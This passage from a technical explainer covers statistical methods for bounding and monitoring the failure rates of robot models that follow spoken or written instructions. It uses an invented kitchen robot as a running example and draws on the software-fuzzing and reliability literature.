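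This is a sound use of a biased search, but it gives only a lower bound on how dangerous a system is. For an upper bound, Nazeri and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson with random responses. A biased search can also give a lower bound when a program generates requests with known probabilities. In the earlier carrot example, "please put the carrot on the plate" made up 5.4% of requests. If the robot fails in all 50 random trials of that phrasing, its failure rate for the phrasing is at least 94% at 95% confidence. Its failure rate across all the program's requests is then at least 5.1%, even if it never fails on anything else.

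Applying the tree itself to a robot would be much harder. Developers would need the probability of every movement and of every physical result, and many VLAs produce continuous movements instead of choosing them from a list. The method also requires that a harmful response stay harmful whatever follows. Breaking a glass meets that condition, but misplacing a carrot doesn't, because the robot can still pick it up and put it on the plate.

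## Estimating the risk from phrasings not yet seen

Users will word some requests in ways that neither random sampling nor a search has found. The kitchen robot's developers can't list these phrasings, but they can estimate how often users will say one. They do this by estimating the unseen mass, which is the total probability of all kinds of phrasing that have not yet appeared in the sample.

### Counting the patterns that appear once

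Suppose the developers run a pilot and draw 1,000 requests at random from its log. They sort the requests into wording patterns. A pattern here is a combination of verb, object name and word order, like the factors in a covering array. In this invented log, 120 patterns appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the unseen mass is

patterns seen exactly once / requests in the sample = 120/1,000 = 12%.

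About one future request in eight will therefore use a pattern that isn't in the log. The developers can estimate this without knowing how many patterns exist or how common each one is.

Alan Turing devised the method during the Second World War, while breaking the German navy's Enigma code. People chose part of each key, a three-letter sequence, from a book, and they tended to favor some entries, such as one at the top of a page. Turing wanted to know how likely the current sequence was to have turned up already. I. J. Good, who worked with him, published the analysis in 1953, as McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*.

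If one request is removed from the log, its pattern is missing from the other 999 only if it appeared once in the full log. This is true of 120 requests. Because the requests are independent draws, a removed request is as likely to have a pattern new to the other 999 as a future request would be. On average, the estimate therefore equals the unseen mass after 999 requests.

The same result follows from algebra. A pattern with probability p is absent from n requests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ to the average unseen mass. It appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is divided by n in the estimate, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to the average estimate. These contributions differ by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for rare patterns. The estimate is therefore too high on average, but by at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points for 1,000 requests.

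The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks the method on a simplified Enigma with 17,576 possible sequences. After 2,000 simulated messages, 802 sequences had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use a new sequence was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used a sequence that had not appeared in the first 2,000.

### How far off the estimate can be

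An estimate from a single log can be wrong by chance. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is at most about 0.62/n for a log of n requests, however the probabilities are distributed. For 1,000 requests, the typical error is therefore at most about 2.5 percentage points. No method can guarantee a typical error below about 1.6 points with that many requests. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, used a computer search to find better formulas for individual samples. These reduced the squared error by about 20%, and the typical error by only about 10%.

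A safety claim needs an upper bound as well as a best guess. McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

unseen mass ≤ f₁/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ)/n),

where f₁ is the number of patterns seen once. For the kitchen robot's log and 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the bound is 12% + 29% = 41%. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006), in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, quote a sharper inequality that McAllester and Ortiz published later. Combining it with the rest of McAllester and Schapire's argument lowers the bound to 26%.

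The developers can get a much tighter bound by reading more requests. They freeze the list of patterns from the first 1,000 requests, draw another 1,000 and count how many use a pattern that isn't on the list. The Clopper-Pearson bound applies because each new request either uses a listed pattern or doesn't. If 120 use an unlisted pattern, the unseen mass is at most 13.8% at 95% confidence. The developers have to sort the new requests by pattern, but they don't need to run any robot trials.

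All these calculations assume independent requests. If the 1,000 requests come from ten households, each with its favourite words, many patterns will repeat within a household. The estimate will then be too low for households outside the pilot.

### From new wording to failure

A new pattern isn't necessarily a failure. Let U be the unseen mass and s the failure rate on requests whose pattern is in the log. The overall failure rate F has two parts, failures on seen patterns and failures on unseen ones. The second part can't be larger than U, so

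F ≤ (1 − U)s + U.

If s is 1% and U is 12%, F is at most 12.9%. Almost all of this bound comes from assuming that the robot fails on every request with an unseen pattern, which is probably far too pessimistic.

The developers can replace this assumption with an estimate by again removing one request at a time. Suppose they run all 1,000 logged requests in simulation. The 120 requests whose pattern appears only once stand in for future requests with unseen patterns. If the robot fails on 18 of these and on 9 of the other 880, then about 1.8% of future requests will be failures on unseen patterns, and about 0.9% will be failures on seen patterns.

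The total is 2.7%, which is the share of the 1,000 trials that failed. The failure rate in a random sample therefore already allows for patterns that haven't appeared, so the developers shouldn't add the unseen mass to it. The split is still useful because it shows that the robot fails on 15% of requests with a new pattern and on 1% of the rest.

A bound on the overall failure rate, F, also limits the failure rate on unseen patterns. Roos and colleagues use the fact that this second rate is at most F/U, where U is the probability that a request has an unseen pattern. If F is at most 1% and U is 12%, the robot fails on at most 8.3% of requests with unseen patterns. When almost all requests have unseen patterns, the two rates are nearly equal. In one of their examples, a sample of 506 cases contained no repeats, so they could conclude with 95% confidence that the sampled cases accounted for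 at most 11% of the total probability. If those cases were phrasings and the overall failure rate were 1%, the robot would fail on at most 1.1% of unseen phrasings.

### How finely to define a pattern

The estimate depends heavily on what the developers count as one kind of phrasing. If they count every exact wording as its own kind, the 392 phrasings in the survey by Watts and Cui contain only 29 repeats. If each repeat matched a different phrasing, 29 phrasings appeared twice and 334 appeared once. If all 29 matched the same phrasing, 362 appeared once. The estimated unseen mass, which is the probability that the next phrasing is new, is therefore between 85% and 92%.

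Broader definitions give lower figures. For the kitchen robot's invented log, they might be:

| What counts as one kind | Kinds seen once in 1,000 requests | Estimated unseen mass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact phrasing | 870 | 87% |
| Verb, object name and word order | 120 | 12% |
| Word order alone | 2 | 0.2% |
| Task | 0 | 0% |

The robot is the same in every row. A broad definition makes the unseen mass small by grouping together phrasings that the robot may handle very differently. For example, "switch on the stove" and "switch on the hot plate" have the same word order and request the same task, but π0.5 performs very differently on them.

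For the same reason, testing a pattern once doesn't show that the robot can handle all its members. One successful trial of a randomly chosen member rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above 95% for that pattern. If the pattern makes up 10% of requests, the robot could still fail on 9.5% of all requests because of that pattern alone.

The developers should define a pattern before they look at the log, or they will be tempted to choose a definition that gives a low estimate. It is sensible to use the broadest definition for which the robot treats all phrasings in a pattern alike. They can check this in simulation by running several phrasings from the same pattern many times each.

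They can also apply the method to failures. Suppose they run 3,000 random simulated trials, count all successes as one kind and sort the 60 failures by what went wrong. If six kinds of failure each appear only once, about 6/3,000, or 0.2%, of future trials will fail in a way they haven't seen. This would be the remaining failure rate if they could repair every known fault without causing new ones, which retraining a VLA doesn't guarantee. If no trial fails, the estimate is zero, and they should use the zero-failure bound of 0.1% instead.

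### How software testers use the unseen mass

Software testers have the same problem on a larger scale. A fuzzer automatically generates inputs and runs them through a program to find faults. After a week without a crash, its users want to know whether to continue. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "software testing as species discovery", applies a method from ecology to this question. An ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest identifies their species and estimates how much of the population belongs to species not yet caught. In *STADS*, each input corresponds to an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program's code, together with whether the program crashes.

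The definition of a species includes whether the input crashes the program. If no input has caused a crash so far, every species that involves one is therefore undiscovered, even those on familiar paths, and the next input can cause a crash only if it belongs to an undiscovered species. The probability that it does, which Böhme calls the discovery probability, is thus an upper limit on the residual risk, which in this setting is the probability that the next input reveals a fault not yet found.

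Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated probability that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore 447/63.6 million, or about seven in a million. After 24 hours it had fallen to about eight in ten million, so finding the next new path would take about 1.3 million inputs, or 15 minutes.

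Without such an estimate, testers tend to look at the time since the last discovery. This was 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, which wrongly suggests that discoveries were speeding up. An estimate of the discovery probability based on this time can change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

Testers can also use the discovery probability to decide when to stop. If a client requires it to be below one in 100 million, they can stop once the estimate falls below that threshold, or predict how many more inputs that will take. The conclusion covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate.

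The Good-Turing calculation works for any independent sample of requests, but the evidence that it helps testers decide when to stop comes from ordinary programs, so applying that evidence to robot instructions is an inference. In ordinary programs, the kinds counted are paths, which record what the program did with an input. A VLA has no comparable paths. Wording patterns record only what the user said, and a familiar pattern may still produce an unfamiliar movement.

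### When one request contains several new things

An input to a program usually runs many pieces of code, and testers often count these pieces instead of whole paths. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, show that this can push the estimated probability above 100%. In their imaginary program, four pieces of code have run exactly once after 99 inputs, which gives an estimate of 4%. The 100th input enters a rarely used part of the program and runs more than 1,000 new pieces, so the estimate jumps to 1,021/100, or 1,021%.

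The count of pieces estimates how many new pieces the next input will run, on average. Testers need the probability that it will run any at all. These quantities are related by

residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ expected number of new pieces.

To fix this, Lee and Böhme count the inputs that contain at least one piece seen only once. In the example, three of the first 100 inputs do, so the estimate is 3%. The idea comes from a method that Ma and Chao developed with classical Chinese poetry in mind, where several rare characters can appear in the same line.

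To compare the methods, they tested eight programs for 24 hours each and repeated every test 20 times. They switched off the fuzzer's feedback so that inputs were independent. To measure the true discovery probability at any point, they ran as many inputs again and counted how many reached new code. The table gives average results for five of the programs, per million inputs:

| Program | True discovery probability | Error of Good-Turing | Error of the new method |
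|---|---|---|---|
| Sqlite3 | 101 | 1,020 | 17 |
| Libxml2 | 295 | 413 | 31 |
| Freetype2 | 54 | 145 | 9 |
| Libjpeg | 2.3 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| Libpng | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Across all eight programs, the new method's median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. The gain was small for programs such as Libpng, where tests rarely reached several new pieces of code at once. Better estimates would also have saved time. For Sqlite3, the discovery probability fell below one in 10,000 after about 5.5 hours, and the new method would have stopped the test after 5.8 hours. Good-Turing's estimate did not fall below that threshold within 24 hours in any of the 20 runs.

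Even the better method is poor at estimating the risk of new faults. On four programs with bugs that random testing could find within a day, its average error was 39 to 348 times the true risk of hitting a new bug, compared with 124 to 3,557 times for Good-Turing. Both methods estimate how often anything new happens, and most new behaviour is harmless. Most new wordings are probably harmless too, since π0.5 handled most ordinary phrasings well.

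If the kitchen robot's developers assign each request to exactly one pattern, the two methods give the same answer. The methods differ if the developers track terms separately, because a single request such as "Deposit the root vegetable on the dinner plate" might introduce three new terms. If 200 terms appear only once in the log, but they occur in only 90 of the 1,000 requests, about 9% of future requests will contain a new term, not 20%.

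### When a search learns from its results

In those tests, Good-Turing mostly overestimated the discovery probability, which was safe but wasted testing time. A search that adapts can cause underestimates instead. When an input reaches new code, AFL normally keeps it and alters it to make further inputs. Inputs that lead to a particular fault can therefore become more likely as the search goes on, so that early results understate what it will find later. In Böhme's libjpeg-turbo example, tests had covered 70.5% of the program's statements after ten minutes. Coverage was forecast to reach 71.7% five minutes later, but it reached 83.3%.

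Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for independent inputs substantially underestimate the risk in an adaptive search. An engineer who stops testing when the estimated risk reaches the permitted level may need to test for orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk falls to that level.

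They also proposed two kinds of correction. One counts only what has appeared once since the search last kept a new input. The other makes a separate estimate for each input the search has kept, then averages the estimates, weighted by how often the search uses each input. Lee and Böhme later tested both on their eight programs. The first was typically too low by a factor of about 2,600, and the second too high by a factor of about 70. Counting inputs instead of pieces of code reduced the second error to a factor of about 33. The underestimate is more dangerous because it could lead a tester to release an unsafe program.

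Searches for failing phrasings, such as Embodied Red Teaming, adapt in a similar way. If a search keeps producing one kind of phrasing, most of its phrasings will fall into patterns already seen, and few patterns will appear only once. The estimated unseen mass will then drop towards zero, even though users' language is as varied as before. The kitchen robot's developers should therefore estimate the unseen mass from a random sample of users' requests and exclude the search's phrasings.

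### Why the number of missing kinds stays unknown

Developers may also want to say that they have found, for example, 90% of all patterns or of all the ways the robot can fail. This is much harder than estimating the unseen mass, because any number of rare patterns or failure types can share a small probability. An unseen mass of 12% could consist of 200 patterns or 200,000.

The statistician Anne Chao therefore proposed estimating only a lower limit on the total. A common version is

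kinds seen + f₁²/(2f₂),

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If the kitchen robot's log contains 120 patterns seen once and 40 seen twice, the estimate is that at least 120²/80 = 180 patterns are missing. Testers often use the formula as an estimate of the total itself, which tends to be too low. In an example from The Fuzzing Book, 200,000 random inputs produced 61 different kinds of behaviour in a small test, and the formula put the total at 65.5. After another 200,000 inputs, the count was already 67.

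Larger programs give worse results. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) examined week-long tests of 32 programs with 11 fuzzers. Code coverage showed no sign of approaching a limit in 31 of the programs. They also tried seven ways of estimating the limit. On programs whose true limit was unknown, further testing exceeded the maximum predicted by each method.

Researchers are still trying to find out why. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues) describes a plan to test whether adaptive bias is the cause by running fuzzers with and without feedback. The plan also includes testing a proposed rule that the estimates become reliable when the number of kinds seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The kitchen robot's log, with 120 kinds seen once and 40 seen twice,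 is far from that point. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to use artificial programs whose true limit is known. Until such tests succeed, a claim to have found most kinds of failure has little support. Such a claim would also matter less to users than the unseen mass, because it counts a daily failure the same as one that happens once a century.

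### Comparison with the zero-failure bound

Suppose the kitchen robot completes n = 1,000 random simulated trials without a failure, and f₁ = 120 wording patterns appear exactly once. Using the Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability, f₁/n, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 12%. Using the zero-failure bound, about 3/n, it is 0.3%. The zero-failure bound is lower whenever more than three patterns appear once.

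When fewer than three kinds of phrasing appear exactly once in n requests, the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen mass (the share of requests phrased in ways not yet seen) is below 3/n, but it is only a best guess. A kind that makes up slightly less than 3/n of requests has more than a 5% chance of never appearing in n of them. A 95% confidence upper bound on the unseen mass therefore cannot reliably be lower than 3/n.

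The difference is large in software testing too. If Böhme's 63.6 million inputs had been independent, the lack of crashes would have put an upper bound of about one in 21 million on the crash rate, roughly 150 times lower than the discovery probability. A long run of independent inputs without a crash is evidence that faults are rare, but the discovery probability is calculated without that evidence. Lee and Böhme call the discovery probability the best possible upper limit when nobody knows which kinds are faults, which is true in the sense that any undiscovered kind might be a fault.

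The unseen mass can give a tighter bound than random trials when requests are much easier to collect than trials are to run, but only under a strong assumption. Suppose the developers find 300 patterns in 100,000 logged requests. They freeze the list and sort another 100,000 requests, of which 100 use a pattern that isn't on it. At 95% confidence, the unseen mass is at most 0.12%. They then run one physical trial of each pattern, and all 300 succeed. If every phrasing in a pattern gave the same result in every scene, the robot could fail only on unseen patterns, so its failure rate would be at most 0.12%. With 300 random trials and no failures, the bound would be 1.0%.

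Current VLAs don't justify that assumption, so the kitchen robot's developers should base their safety claim on the random trials. They can use the unseen mass to decide when they have collected enough requests and which patterns to add to their simulated tests.

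## Applying the bound to other users and to large deployments

Suppose the kitchen robot completes 300 random requests without a failure, which puts an upper bound of 1.0% on its failure rate. The requests came from volunteers who live near the developers. Customers will word their requests differently, so the developers can't apply the bound to customers without assuming how much their requests differ from the volunteers'.

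### Two ways to correct the bound

Let p(x) be the probability of request x among the volunteers, q(x) its probability among customers, and f(x) the probability that the robot fails on it. A request here includes everything that affects the result, such as the wording, the scene and the speaker's voice. The customers' failure rate minus the volunteers' is

Σ [q(x) − p(x)] f(x).

Since f(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the robot always fails on the requests that customers make more often than volunteers and never fails on the others. It then equals the total extra probability of those requests, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If that distance is at most r, then

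customers' failure rate ≤ volunteers' failure rate + r.

If r is 0.05, a 1% bound becomes 6%. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) proves more generally that the average of a bounded quantity changes by at most its range times this distance.

The developers might instead assume that no request is more than w times as likely among customers as among volunteers. Then q(x) is at most w × p(x) for every request, so

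customers' failure rate ≤ w × volunteers' failure rate.

With w at 5, a bound of 1% becomes 5%.

Adding r allows for requests that volunteers would never make, but the result can't be lower than r. Multiplying by w keeps a small bound small, but w is infinite if customers say even one thing that volunteers never would. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, note a similar problem in training, where guarantees that rely on such ratios typically become vacuous if the training data don't cover everything that comes up in use. The developers can also combine the two corrections. If customers make some requests more than w times as often as volunteers do, and the excess adds up to a share r of all requests, the new bound is w times the original plus r. With w at 2 and r at 0.01, a bound of 1% becomes 3%.

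In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) derived the correction, which multiplies the bound by w, for systems that shut down nuclear reactors. They sort events into classes and set w to the largest ratio of a class's share of events in use to its share of the tests. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests, six of them from one rare class, and the bound is 0.1%. If that class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of events in use, w is 51 and the bound rises to 5.1%, compared with 4.0% from an exact calculation.

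Extra tests of the rare class would have prevented most of this increase. With 300 more of these tests, a ten-point rise in any one class's share would raise the bound to at most 0.22%. The kitchen robot's developers could likewise run extra trials of sentence fragments or nicknames in case customers use them more than volunteers do.

### Why test results can't supply r or w

The volunteers' requests would be the same whoever bought the robot, so they contain no information about r or w. To learn about either, the developers need a sample of customers' requests.

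Even with such a sample, they can't compare exact phrasings. Almost every phrasing in Watts and Cui's survey was different, so two surveys of the same population would share few phrasings, and r would seem close to 1 when it was really zero. Broad groups are easier to compare. If nicknames appear in 1% of volunteers' requests and 6% of customers', then r is at least 0.05 and w at least 6, apart from sampling error. These are only lower limits, because customers' wording may also differ from volunteers' within each group, and a safe bound needs upper limits. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes reweighting existing test results by how often each class should occur in use, which works only if the tests within each class resemble use.

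A pilot in customers' homes is more useful as a source of new test requests. If the developers draw 300 requests at random from the pilot's logs, recreate the scenes and see no failures, the 1% bound applies to the pilot's customers without correction. The developers then need r or w only to correct for differences between these customers and later ones.

Another option is to make the tests harder than actual use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, show that if kinds of input with higher failure rates are more common in testing than in use, the failure rate in use can't be higher than in testing. But the developers must know which kinds are harder, which is difficult with current VLAs. For example, few people would have guessed that π0.5 would always follow "switch on the stove" but almost never "switch on the hot plate".

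### Languages, dialects and voices

The clearest measurements of a change in users' language come from Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?* They translated the LIBERO instructions into nine languages with Google Translate, had people check the results, and ran two robot models on them. The success rates were:

| LIBERO suite | OpenVLA-OFT, English | OpenVLA-OFT, other languages | π0.5, English | π0.5, other languages |
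|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 49–64% | 97.8% | 68–75% |
| Object | 98.4% | 73–98% | 98.8% | 68–81% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 6–15% | 97.6% | 11–17% |
| Long | 94.5% | 65–84% | 93.4% | 71–78% |

On Goal, where the scene doesn't identify the task, both models did little better in languages other than English than a robot that picks one of the ten tasks at random. π0.5 failed in 86% of trials on average in those languages, compared with 2.4% in English. If 10% of requests came in those languages, its failure rate would be 10.8%. Adding r = 0.1 to the English rate gives a limit of 12.4%, so the additive correction isn't always very pessimistic.

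These results concern translations and don't show how robots handle the English of second-language speakers. Most evidence on dialects comes from other AI systems. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that rewriting requests to email agents in English dialects lowered performance on all three benchmarks. The rewrites were a deliberate worst case, using as many features of each dialect as speakers have been known to use.

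For spoken instructions, Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, modified π0.5 to take sound directly instead of text. They compared two ways of training it and tested both on ten synthetic voices with accents absent from training, with 500 trials per result:

| Training method | Suite | Familiar voices | New accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter for speech and movement | Spatial | 69.0% | 68.4% |
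| One adapter for speech and movement | Object | 69.0% | 38.0% |
| Separate adapters | Spatial | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| Separate adapters | Object | 86.0% | 84.8% |

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that developers train while leaving the original model fixed. The first method lost 31 points on one suite and almost nothing on the other, so testing on only one suite could have missed the problem. The new voices came from a different speech synthesiser, which may account for part of the loss. Ten voices are also a small sample of accents, however many trials each gets.

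Most robots that take speech convert it to text first. *Talking to Robots* (Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) tested four speech recognisers on recordings of people. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, was 6% to 11% for accented speech, 18% to 24% for spontaneous speech and 19% to 31% for noisy recordings. For children and older people it was 48% to 148%. The rate can exceed 100% because recognisers sometimes invent text, especially when the recording contains a single word. This could affect robots, since many commands are short. Some of the recordings came from children with a cleft lip and palate and from people with dementia, so the 48% to 148% range overstates the error rate for ordinary children's speech.

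The word error rate is a poor guide to the robot's failure rate. In *Mind the Accent Gap* (2026), a study of a financial voice assistant, one speech recogniser had a word error rate of 49.8% in overlapping speech, yet the assistant produced exactly the right command 67% of the time. Most of the errors were in filler words, and words such as "groceries" were usually recognised correctly. Conversely, a kitchen robot could fail because of a single wrong word if the instruction depends on it, as it might with "plate".

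A small loss in percentage points can also be a large relative loss if the success rate was already low. *RealWebAssist* (2025) found that background noise raised a web assistant's word error rate from 1.4% to 28.1% and lowered its task success by 1.9 percentage points, from about 8.4% to 6.5%. The assistant therefore lost more than a fifth of its successes.

As customers use the robot, they also tend to drop phrasings that fail. Suppose the kitchen robot fails on 3% of new owners' requests and 0.5% of experienced owners'. If sales grow until half of all requests come from new owners, the overall failure rate will rise to 1.75%, even though the robot and the rate within each group haven't changed. Owners who find that the robot works well may also start to make harder requests.

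### Bounds for separate groups

A robot can have a low overall failure rate and still fail often for one group of users. Suppose children make 5% of requests, and the robot fails on 15% of theirs and 0.3% of everyone else's. Its overall failure rate is about 1%. A random sample of 300 requests would include only about 15 from children. In general, if the overall failure rate is at most F, a group that makes a share g of the requests can have a failure rate as high as F/g. For F = 1% and g = 5%, that is 20%.

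A 1% bound for one group takes 299 trials without a failure, so five groups need 1,495. If the kitchen robot's developers divide their 300 physical trials equally, each group gets 60, and 60 trials without a failure give a bound of 4.9%. When all five groups pass, the developers can state at 95% confidence that every group's failure rate is below 4.9%. They don't have to divide the 5% error among the groups, because the statement is wrong only if some group has a higher rate, and that group would pass its 60 trials less than 5% of the time. The bound also holds for the five groups combined, even if their shares change.

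Publishing a separate bound for each of the five groups requires a higher confidence level for each bound. If each has 99% confidence, all five will be correct together at least 95% of the time, and 60 trials without a failure then give an upper bound of 7.4% on a group's failure rate.

The trials must also come from enough people. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) tested a robot's speech module on 30 commands, each spoken by three people. The average accuracy was 97.9%, with a 95% interval of 91.9% to 100% that correctly treats the three people as the sample. But a module that works perfectly for three randomly chosen speakers could still fail for up to 63% of all speakers, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

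Scores can also vary within a group. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, speakers in the category "Other British" had the lowest scores under most conditions with every model. The category combines several regional accents, and speakers with one of them could score much lower than the group's average.

### From a rate to daily failures

At one failure in 10,000 requests, a kitchen robot that takes 25 requests a day fails about once every 400 days. A fleet of 2,000 such robots takes 50,000 requests a day and fails about five times a day, or roughly 1,800 times a year. A 1% bound on the failure rate allows the fleet as many as 500 failures a day.

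The company may tolerate five failures a day if the robots only misplace carrots, but not if they use the wrong burner. If failures are independent, the rate of dangerous failures must be below about one in 356 million for the whole fleet to have a 95% chance of avoiding one for a year. Showing that by random testing would take more than a billion trials without a dangerous failure.

Failures in a fleet may not be independent. All 2,000 robots run the same model, so if customers pick up a phrase from a popular recipe video and the model misinterprets it, many robots may fail on the same evening.

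### Forecasting the worst requests from a small test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose a way to predict failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They use the fact that a language model can come close to a harmful answer without giving it. For each test request, they calculate p, the probability of the harmful answer, and convert it to a score:

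ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The highest score among 1,000 requests is usually higher than the highest among 100. To predict how it will continue to rise, they assume that far above the average, the share S of requests that score above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest test scores and extends the line. In a deployment of n requests, the predicted top score is the one where S equals 1/n. The assumption of a straight tail comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample tend towards one of three types of distribution, and one of these, the Gumbel, has such a tail.

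Their main tests used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all written by a language model. They forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 requests from only 100, 500 or 1,000. They also forecast the share of requests above a given probability, and the chance that at least one answer in as many as 500,000 would be harmful. They compared their method with one that assumes the scores follow a normal distribution. The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

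| Quantity forecast | Straight-tail method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability for any request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50. Still, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. Only 34% were too low, compared with 72% of those made with the normal distribution. These results are useful for planning, but they don't provide a bound with a known confidence level.

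In all these tests, the small and large sets came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues do not account for differences between test requests and real ones, and they say that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses. Their forecasts therefore address the size of a deployment but do not solve the problem of r and w.

Later tests gave mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used a related method on 309 harmful questions with 25 paraphrases each. Estimates from a random 30% of these 7,725 phrasings reliably predicted the worst risk in the other 70%. This was an easier test, because the larger set was only about twice the size of the smaller one and probably contained paraphrases of most of the same questions.

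Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the original method on real user messages marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example chosen to show a large error, they used 250 messages to forecast the highest probability among another 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

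They explain that the method needs a straight tail and a test set that includes the kinds of request with the highest scores. If a dangerous kind is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in use, the line describes only the other kinds. They also prove that even if the test and use distributions differ only slightly by common measures, the gap between their highest scores can be arbitrarily large in a big enough deployment. They propose training the model until the forecast is accurate. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, but only by a factor of about three on the toxic messages.

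Applying the method to the kitchen robot would take many trials. One pass through a language model gives the probability of a particular answer, but the developers would have to estimate each phrasing's failure rate from repeated trials. Their 3,000 simulated trials allow 50 on each of 60 phrasings, too few to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from 0.01%. Forecasting the worst phrasing would also add little, since researchers have already found phrasings on which VLAs nearly always fail. Forecasting how many requests use such phrasings would be more useful.

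### When an update invalidates the bound

A bound applies to the version of the robot that the developers tested. It still holds after an update that can't affect the robot's movements, such as a new colour scheme for its phone app. But retraining the model or changing the camera, speech recogniser or software library can change how the robot responds to any phrasing, so the earlier trials no longer guarantee the bound.

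The international safety standard IEC 61508 is similarly strict. Salako and colleagues report that it accepts a record of past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict, since small changes seldom make a system much less reliable. They suggest estimating the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, and using that estimate to carry over part of the earlier confidence. The estimate could come, for instance, from how often similar changes have caused harm. For VLAs, such an estimate is hard to justify, because retraining a robot to handle troublesome phrasings may make it worse at ordinary ones.

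Comparing the old and new versions directly doesn't save many trials. The new version's failure rate is at most the old version's rate plus the share of requests on which only the new version fails. To show that this share is below 1%, the developers need about 300 random comparisons without such a case. With 300 trials of the new version alone, and no failures, they could already bound its failure rate at 1%.

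Companies can limit the harm from a bad update by installing it on a few robots first. Gao and colleagues recommend supervised trials on a small subset that covers the different hardware and workloads, because the fleet's average performance can improve even while one type of gripper gets worse. They add that restoring the old version doesn't undo physical damage such as a spilled sample.

### Renewing the bound during use

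Deployed robots receive the requests that developers most need to review. If the developers review a random 300 of a week's requests and find no failures, they have a 1% bound for that week's customers, scenes and software, and they don't need r or w. At 50,000 requests a day, reviewing a random 1% would give 500 trials a day, and six days without a failure would lower the bound to 0.1%. The sample must come from all requests, because many customers won't report a failure. If they report only one in ten, a true failure rate of 5% will appear to be 0.5%.

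The developers also need to know when to stop and investigate. Podkopaev and Ramdas give a method that raises an alarm when performance gets worse, but not when users' behavior changes harmlessly. After every checked request, it updates a lower bound on the failure rate in use. It raises the alarm if this bound exceeds an upper bound on the failure rate in testing by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound is a confidence sequence, so the developers can monitor it continuously and still keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below 5%.

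For the kitchen robot, the developers could give half of that 5% to each bound. The 300 clean trials then give an upper bound of 1.2%, and adding a tolerance of 0.8 percentage points sets the alarm threshold at 2%. If the failure rate in use rises to 5%, a well-chosen betting method needs about 250 checked requests on average to raise the alarm. The large fleet's reviewers check that many in half a day, but a pilot with ten robots would have to check every request for a day.

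Some systems try to predict failure while the robot is still moving, and updates can make these predictions less accurate too. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) tested such monitors on 434 recorded runs of four VLAs. On its original task, a fixed monitor gave a failed run a higher warning score than a successful one 62% of the time. After a change of task or model version, this fell to 54%, where 50% is chance. A monitor that learned from the outcome of each run reached 66%, but it depends on someone correctly recording whether every run succeeded.

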